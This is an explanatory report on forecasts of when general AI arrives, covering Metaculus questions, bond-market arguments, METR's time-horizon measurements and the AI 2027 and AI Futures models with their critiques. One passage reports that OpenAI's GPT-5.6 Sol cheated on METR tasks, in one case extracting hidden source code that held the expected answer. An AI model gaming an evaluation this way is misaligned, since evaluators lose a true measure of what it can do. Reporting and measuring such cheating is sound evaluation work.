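Anyone can make a forecast on Metaculus and revise it at any time. The platform's best-known AI question is Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which about 1,900 people have answered. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median moved unevenly from near 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

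| Date of reading | Median | Middle half of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | – |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | – |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 |
| Between July and October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The median forecast date moved later by more than three years during 2025, a year of rapid progress, and then earlier by more than two years within a few months in 2026. The most recent forecast, from Metaculus, predates the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It gives a one in four chance that strong AI arrives by March 2028 and a one in four chance that it has not arrived by October 2036.

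These forecasters are predicting when a single AI system will meet four conditions. It must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, average at least 90% on MMLU, solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt, and use robotic hardware to assemble a model car from the instructions. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the question from another forecasting site, resolves if somebody demonstrates a system that meets every condition, if a system's developers credibly state that it would, or if a committee of the question's author and two AI experts votes that it does.

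Some of these criteria make the date earlier than the arrival of strong AI, because a system could satisfy the list and still be unable to do many jobs, and a company's word may be enough to show that it has. Sarma and colleagues think that the need for checkable criteria probably makes platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. The model car requirement makes the date later, because AI that could do all remote work would not qualify if it could not also work with small plastic parts. Requiring all four items also makes the date later. If each had an independent 80% chance of being met by some year, the chance of all four being met would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

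A related Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI requires a single system to meet a list of criteria, including passing a particular kind of Turing test and learning the old video game Montezuma's Revenge from limited play. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) reported a median forecast in July 2023 of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020. That date passed without a system meeting the criteria, and the latest median is September 2027. These forecasts were too early in a period when most others were too late, most likely because no AI company has much to gain from preparing one system for that exact list.

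AI systems now compete on Metaculus too. In October 2025 the platform's median forecast was that AI would surpass people at forecasting on Metaculus in January 2031. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents held five of the top ten places in one Metaculus tournament. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) describes a separate contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin far too small to be statistically significant. AI can therefore produce skilled forecasts cheaply, but it earned its record on short-term questions, as the superforecasters did. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) lists conditional forecasting among the abilities researchers have yet to test.

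### Would interest rates rise?

Betting markets work badly for distant events, although they ought to reward people who know better. A trader who thinks there is a 50% chance that strong AI will arrive by 2040, and who could earn 4% a year elsewhere, should pay only 29 cents in 2026 for a share that pays $1 in 2040 if it has arrived. Few people want to lock up money for 14 years, and wealthy traders can move prices in a market with few participants.

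The bond market is enormous, and its traders already bet on the distant future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that their beliefs about AI should show up in long-term real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. ("EMH" is the efficient market hypothesis, the view that prices already reflect what is known.) People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. In both cases lenders would demand a higher return. A standard formula puts the two effects together:

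*r* = *ρ* + *θg* + *δ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, *θ* is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. With *ρ* at 1%, *θ* at 1 and growth at 2%, *r* is 3%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, *r* would be 31%.

Nobody is certain, so the realistic effect is much smaller. Twenty years of 30% growth would make people about 190 times richer, and an extra dollar would be worth almost nothing to them. A bond that pays out in 30 years would be nearly worthless to its owner if transformative AI arrived well before then, whether it brought riches or extinction. If the probability of that is *p*, the bond's price falls by a fraction *p*, and the yearly return that buyers demand rises by −ln(1 − *p*)/30. The rise is 2.3 percentage points if *p* is 50%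 and 0.7 if it is 20%.

Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), explained how one might use asset prices to forecast AI's arrival. By the arithmetic above, low rates are good evidence that traders did not think explosive growth or extinction more likely than not. It is hard to tell from rates whether traders saw a 20% chance, because that would raise rates by about 0.7 points, and government borrowing or a change in saving habits can easily move them that much.

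Other economists and readers have questioned the mechanism. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth brings new goods as well as more of the existing ones. If AI will produce treatments that add decades of healthy life, a dollar may be worth more in 2045 than now, and people would save for then. Some readers also doubted that people who fear extinction borrow and spend. They may plan for the future in which they survive, since their plans matter only in that case.

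*Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) examined American bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024, and found that long-term yields tended to fall. In theory, yields rise when traders expect explosive growth or extinction. If the theory is right, the releases made traders think these outcomes less likely, perhaps because they had expected more from the models. Traders may also not have been thinking about transformative AI at all.

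Even a perfectly informed bond market would forecast AI's effect on the economy rather than its arrival, and strong AI could exist for years before growth took off. On Metaculus, a group of only 35 forecasters expects the world economy to be growing about 7.4% a year five years after AGI. A 50% chance of growth at that pace from the mid-2030s would add about 1.1 percentage points to the 30-year rate, half as much as the same chance of 30% growth.

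## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete, 2025 to 2026

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. Forecasting strong AI this way requires a trend in what AI can do. Training compute measures only what developers put into a model, and test scores stop being informative as they approach 100%. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a way to measure time horizon, the length of tasks that an AI can complete, which has no maximum in principle.

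### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to its results dashboard, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took two hours and another took eight, it is a four-hour task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's work, gives the example of speeding up a Python program by running it on a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.

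AI models then attempt the same tasks. METR connects each model to software that lets it use tools, and runs it six times on each task. A program grades the results, and people review any run that may have involved cheating.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

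Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *h* and *β* are fitted separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are therefore (*h*/*t*)^*β*.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* puts the model's 80% horizon at about 15 minutes. Its odds of success therefore rose from even at one hour to 4 to 1 at a quarter of that length, so *β* was about 1. With that slope, the model should succeed on 67% of half-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

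The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model spends on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a single task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

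### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) applied the method to models released since 2019, using 170 tasks. The horizon grew from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly 11 doublings in six years, or about one every seven months. Growth seemed faster since 2024, but there were too few models to rule out chance.

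METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, expanded the test to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The estimated growth rate over the whole period stayed the same, but recent growth looked faster.

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
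| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of the change came from the choice of tasks. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours. METR had first reported 14.5 hours, then corrected an error in its curve fitting. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that the confidence interval was wide because only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. The dashboard now carries a warning that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

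Cheating made the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol even less certain. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

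By the autumn, METR was relying on other evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one task about speeding up the training of a small language model and on information that Anthropic supplied.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an updated test that includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

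Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model and now works at METR, expected in January 2026 that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this forecast already looked much too low, and she guessed more than 100 hours. A horizon of a working week is at the top of her January range but well below her March guess, though OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since GPT-6 Astra.

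### From 16 hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. According to AI Futures Project, they chose a month for two reasons. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who have a month to work could also write large applications, found startups and make new scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly how long a new employee takes to become useful, so an AI that can complete month-long tasks might be able to pick up the background knowledge a job requires. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 put month-long tasks within AI's reach in 2030, and extrapolating the faster trend since 2024 put them within reach in 2027.

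From 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 167/16 = 10.4, or 3.4 doublings, to reach a working month of 167 hours. If each doubling takes 105 days, this takes 355 days, until March 2027. If each takes seven months, it takes about 24 months, until March 2028. If the true horizon in March 2026 was 32 hours, both dates are one doubling time earlier.

The newer figures give a similar result. Task length would have to double 2.1 times to grow from 40 hours in November 2026 to 167 hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would reach 167 hours in mid-2027.

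*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extrapolates METR's trends to estimate when AI will be able to complete tasks that take people a working week, month and year. To get a range of dates, it refits the trend line to 10,000 random resamples of the models. The range reflects differences between models but not the uncertainty in METR's tasks, which is now the larger problem.

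### Long tasks and the people who time them

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that most of METR's tasks no longer help measure the best models. Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, and these results barely affect the estimate of a horizon of many hours, which depends almost entirely on the long tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is a range of 3.6 doublings, more than it takes to get from 16 hours to a working month.

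METR staff replied that the interval mostly reflects uncertainty about the tasks. Every model attempts the same tasks, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the overlapping intervals suggest. They agreed that the test needed longer tasks but said money alone would not produce them. Collecting even an incomplete set of human completion times took several researcher-years, and most jobs that take a person more than 16 hours depend on other people or on outside information. METR and Epoch AI tried another approach with MirrorCode, in which models rebuild existing software. Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch AI thinks would take an engineer weeks. But the tasks were less representative than METR's others, and models could already do some of them before the test was finished.

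The human times are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and estimated the rest. It also ignores failed attempts, which can make a hard task look shorter than it is, because the people who would have taken longest may give up. According to AI Futures Project, METR's human testers would have a horizon of only about an hour if they were scored as models are, probably because few people will spend weeks on an artificial task for limited pay.

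ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to see how much errors in the human task times matter. Including failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all the tasks equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. At 105 days per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves the date when models can complete tasks that take a person a working month by about four months. The slope could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to better people. In that case, the long tasks are longer than they appear, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports.

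The fitted curve may also be the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a model needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, which probably explains some of the fast growth in those years. It doesn't explain the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, which was entirely above that range. The horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months.

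*How to game the METR plot* argues that the straight line on METR's chart is close to a tautology, because the logistic formula multiplies the horizon by a similar factor for each additional task solved. This is a fair point about the scale, since the horizon is largely a model's overall success rate in different units. But the formula does not affect how many months pass between improvements, which is what forecasters extrapolate.

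### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a computer can check the answers. Most jobs are messier. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. METR itself found that models do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks whether it runs.

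The human testers were also new to each task. METR compares them to a freelancer or a new hire, who takes much longer than someone who already knows the project. Readers discussing *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* put the difference at 5 to 18 times. A model might therefore need a horizon of 5 to 18 months by METR's measure to match an experienced employee on a month of work. At 105 days per doubling, getting there from a one-month horizon would take another 8 to 14 months. The same readers expected the gap to be smaller for long projects, since a newcomer has time to catch up.

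Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside the companies. METR hasn't measured the horizons of all the models, so he estimated them from their scores on Epoch AI's general index of AI ability. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, the horizon on real work would trail the test horizon by five doublings, or about a year and a half at the 105-day pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening. If so, the doubling time on real work would also be longer, which would be more serious for forecasters than a constant lag.

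His critics replied that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. This could greatly lower the measured 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible at any length, a model must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall, which is odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If *β* is 1, the measured 80% horizon falls to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Impossible tasks can therefore explain part of the gap, but they would have to make up nearly 20% of all tasks to explain a factor of 33.

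Other tests also show a gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR's November update included tasks that need judgement, such as designing new tests of AI and scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers considered none of the models' tests useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring the arguments.

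METR has found that time horizons in other fields also grow exponentially, but from different starting points. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The arrival of strong AI may therefore depend more on the fields with the shortest horizons than on software.

### Which horizon would replace a programmer?

Even within software, nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to equal the best human coders. When the AI Futures Project asked forecasters, one answered six weeks on average, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to 4,000 hours, or two working years. That range covers eight doublings, which take 2.3 years at 105 days each and 4.6 years at seven months each. Another forecaster, Eli Lifland, gave an interval that extended to 1,200 years. He was unsure how well METR's tasks represent real projects, and thought that an AI able to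 do a few months of real work might have an enormous horizon on the test. Models have since passed 16 hours and AI companies still employ programmers, so the low end of the first forecaster's range was too low.

The required success rate also matters. An AI that fails half the time is useful if someone can easily check its work and have it try again, but one that works unattended has to be more reliable. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon reaches any given length two doublings later. METR says the two have grown at very similar rates. Some readers of *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January revision, thought that in early 2026 the 80% horizon had returned to its older, slower trend while the 50% horizon grew faster. Others suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% estimates. METR doesn't try to measure a 99%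 horizon, because that would require many more tasks and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

### Will the pace hold?

The faster growth in task length since 2024 coincided with heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. At first, reinforcement learning used a tiny share of the computing power for training, so companies could increase it many times over at little cost. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in task length would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of that computing power and could grow only as fast as the total.

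Larger investments in reinforcement learning do not always bring a sudden jump. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought they might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached between two and four hours, depending on the task set. He put the doubling time for 2025 at about 135 days, which was faster than before but without very large jumps. The predicted slowdown had not appeared by November 2026 either, if the 3.6-month doubling time is right.

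The AI Futures Project argues that the length of tasks AI can complete could start to grow faster than exponentially. People handle long projects by dividing them into parts, keeping track of progress and learning what they need as they go. Someone who can do this for a year can probably do it for ten, so an AI might need fewer new skills to go from year-long tasks to century-long ones than it needed to go from one-second tasks to day-long ones. AI could also speed up the research that improves it. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which grows faster, but a speed-up that begins only at long horizons would not have been visible yet.

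The table extrapolates from a 50% horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 under four assumptions. In the third column, the doubling time returns to seven months at the start of 2027. In the fourth, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The rows for 80% success assume that the 80% horizon stays at a quarter of the 50% horizon.

| Horizon reached | 105-day doubling | Seven-month doubling | 105 days, slowing in 2027 | 105 days, then ever faster |
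|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% success | March 2027 | March 2028 | May 2027 | January 2027 |
| Working month, 80% success | October 2027 | May 2029 | July 2028 | June 2027 |
| Working year (2,000 hours), 50% success | March 2028 | April 2030 | June 2029 | September 2027 |
| Working year, 80% success | October 2028 | June 2031 | August 2030 | December 2027 |

A slowdown in 2027 would add only about two months to the wait for AI that can complete tasks of a working month with 50% success, because most of the required growth would already have happened. It would add nearly two years to the wait for AI that can complete tasks of a working year with 80% success. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the last, starting at 105 days, all the doublings together would take only 1,050 days (105/0.1), and the horizon would pass every finite length by early 2029. This follows from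 the formula, and nobody has tested whether anything like it happens at horizons beyond a few days.

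## The AI 2027 forecast and its successor model, 2025 to August 2026

Extending a trend in time horizon assumes that AI research will continue at about the same pace. That assumption fails if AI takes over a large part of the research, because better AI would then speed up the research that produces still better AI. To include this feedback, a forecaster needs a model of how research turns into progress.

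The best-known forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, a leading AI company automates its coding early in 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of the year. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. The Project has since corrected the forecasting model behind the scenario, then replaced it and extended the replacement.

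### Research that speeds itself up

Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy estimates how much the feedback could shorten the time between AI that can automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the model gave about 12 years if only people did the research, and about five if AI took over research tasks as it improved. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of the model is three production functions, one each for software research, hardware research and the rest of the economy. Each combines labour, capital and effective compute.

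Thomas Kwa's much smaller model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), covers only software research, which makes the mathematics easier to follow. Research output depends on people and on computing power:

*R* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ*

Here *L* is the number of human researchers, *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *C* is computing power, which researchers need for experiments. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so if AI does half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. The exponents *α* and *ζ* are below 1 because doubling the staff does not double the results.

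A second equation turns research into progress:

growth rate of *S* = *R*/*S*^*β*

*S* is software efficiency, the amount of effective compute a company gets from each unit of computing power. As *S* rises, researchers use up the easier ideas, so the same research output brings slower growth in *S*. The exponent *β* sets how quickly this happens. *f* rises with effective compute, *C* × *S*, along an S-shaped curve, completing the feedback loop.

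Kwa assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026. With values near the middle of Kwa's ranges (*α* = 0.2, *ζ* = 0.7 and *β* = 0.65), research output must grow 5^0.65 = 2.8-fold a year to keep up that pace. In Kwa's projection, the workforce doubles each year until 2029 and computing power grows 2.6-fold, which together raise research output 2^0.2 × 2.6^0.7 = 2.2-fold. To make up the difference, AI's share of the tasks would have to rise from 50% to 85% in a year.

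If AI did 99% of the tasks in this model, each remaining task would get 100 times as many people. Research output would be only 2.5 times as high (100^0.2) as with no automation, because experiments would still need computing power.

### The April 2025 forecast

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, a stricter milestone than the Automated Coder. To reach it, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

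The forecast used two methods, one of which extended the trend in time horizon. It started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years on METR's tasks, while Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. Without counting any help from AI, Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that growth would slow. The model added about four months to make the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than they release. It then shortened the wait to allow for AI's help with research. Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast.

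Lifland put more weight on the other method, which he and Jurkovic called benchmarks and gaps. It first estimated when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR had timed people for up to eight hours. It then added time to close the gaps between those tasks and the real job. Lifland allowed 18 months for longer tasks, three for large codebases, six for working without ready-made feedback and about seven for speed and cost. He added 5.5 months for gaps he had not thought of. He estimated all these times at the 2024 pace of progress, so AI's help would shorten them too.

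With Lifland's inputs, the horizon method gave a median date of August 2027, and the benchmarks-and-gaps method gave December 2028. His overall median was 2030 because he expected most of the factors missing from the models to cause delay. Jurkovic's overall median was 2028, and the combined median of three professional forecasters from FutureSearch was 2033. The authors set the scenario in 2027 because they considered it the most likely single year, although their medians were later.

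Lifland corrected the model in May 2025 after comments from a reader, Peter Johnson. The original assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research, software would keep improving twice as fast forever, which is equivalent to setting *β* to zero in the equations above. Allowing for diminishing returns made the horizon method's median 13 months later, and with some smaller changes it became February 2029.

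### A curve that reaches infinity

The most detailed criticism was *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. It focused on the case in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months (4.5/0.1), near the end of 2028, whatever its starting length.

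The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach Lifland's ten working years from two starting points, before any help from AI.

| 80% horizon at the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

A Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

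titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past about equally well. By 2030, one of them gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The data available in 2025 could not settle which was right, so the choice of curve largely determined the date.

When run backwards, the model implied that AI was progressing 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3–30%. This exposed an error in how the code interpolated the research speed multiplier between present-day AI and a superhuman coder. Lifland had meant to interpolate the extra speed, which is the multiplier minus one, but the code interpolated the multiplier itself. If the multiplier is 1.1 now and 8.5 with a superhuman coder, the extra speed halfway should be √(0.1 × 7.5) = 0.87, which makes the multiplier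 1.87. The code's method gives √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06.

The AI Futures Project replied in December 2025 with *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Fixing the interpolation error alone moved the median nine months later. Together, the corrections, most of them prompted by titotal and Johnson, moved the horizon method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The Project paid each critic $500.

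But the authors kept the faster-than-exponential curve, and thought they should have given it more than 45%. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such an AI, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point. They replied to the nanosecond test that an AI with a much shorter horizon would be on an earlier and slower part of the same curve, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time.

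That reply is consistent, but the forecast still depends heavily on how much faster each doubling is than the last. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *d* times as long as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after *T*/(1 − *d*) months. With *T* at 4.5, that is 90 months if *d* is 0.95, 45 if it is 0.9 and 30 if it is 0.85. Nobody can measure *d* precisely enough to tell these values apart. Lifland once estimated how hard different doublings would be without checking what *d* his answers implied. It was 0.93 when he compared tasks of hours with tasks of weeks, and 0.7 when he compared weeks with years. The argument from infinite horizons doesn't settle the value of *d*, because it doesn't show *when* growth has to speed up.

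titotal's wider complaint was that people were basing life decisions on a model with little theory behind it and a poor fit to past data. The authors replied that some decisions depend on a view about AI whether or not anyone states it. For example, law school is a large cost that pays off over a whole career, so it makes less sense if strong AI is near. They think a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. This is a good reason to build such models, but it is no evidence for the dates that come out of them.

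### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 model with one that simulates a leading AI company's software research and divides the future into three stages.

The first stage ends with an Automated Coder (AC). The modellers guess what time horizon an AC would need and use METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute that would take. The simulation then increases effective compute year by year until it reaches that amount. The simulation accounts for AI's growing help with research and for slower growth in computing power and hiring.

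Once AI does all the coding, the company can set up experiments quickly but has limited computing power to run them. Progress in the second stage therefore depends on research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose taste matches that of the best human researcher.

The third stage runs from there to superintelligence, which the Project defines as AI that is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Better taste lets AI learn more from each experiment, but good ideas also become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the one before, even with no extra computing power. With Lifland's median inputs, improvements in taste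 alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the last. But his inputs are uncertain, and in 38% of the simulations the doublings get faster. After adjusting for things the model leaves out, such as AI designing and making better chips, he gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an AC within a year and a 60% chance within three.

With Lifland's median inputs, the new model put a superhuman coder in December 2031, while the old model had put it in January 2027. Both dates assume faster-than-exponential growth. Two of the five years came from assuming that AI has less effect on research before it can do all the coding, partly because the new model included diminishing returns that the original had ignored. Slower growth in computing power and staff, counting the computing power needed for experiments, and new estimates of other inputs each added about a year. Only about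 seven months of the shift came from new evidence that 80% horizons had grown more slowly than expected. Because most of the shift came from corrections to the model, the forecast could move again if someone finds another mistake.

The new model is also complicated. METR counts 33 parameters and found that changing one of them, the rate at which horizon doublings get easier, could move the AC's arrival from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and does not use time horizon. It leaves out research taste, and AI never does all of the research. Even so, its median date for AI to do 99% of AI research is 2032. Kwa suspects that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

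This gives the larger model modest support. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the alternative and took its inputs largely from other forecasting models and from asking around, so the two models are not independent. The date also depends on how much AI must improve to automate more of the work. Kwa estimates that raising the automated share of tasks from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute.

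### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead addressed the weakest part of their model, the guess at the time horizon an AC would need (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They kept the time-horizon method and added two other ways, or anchors, to estimate the effective compute an AC would require. One uses the leading AI company's revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of that company's software engineers.

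The revenue anchor relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines AI models' results on many tests into a single score. In the AI Futures Model, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. In August 2026 the best AI scored 161, and the top score was rising by about 15 points a year. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points. The modellers extend this relationship to the revenue they expect of a company that has just built an AC. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. How much revenue an AC would bring in is also unclear.

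The three forecasters give the most weight to uplift. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate uplift minus one. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂19 = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the AC in May 2028.

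The table changes one of these inputs at a time.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Uplift at AC | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | March 2030 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The last row uses the uplift that the full model implies for an AC. Kokotajlo thinks this is a little too high, but it changes the result by less than four months. This low sensitivity is the main advantage of using uplift instead of time horizon, where plausible requirements for an AC differ by eight doublings or more.

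But uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 4 on average, but METR had earlier found that people systematically overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, which suggests a higher figure for coding alone.

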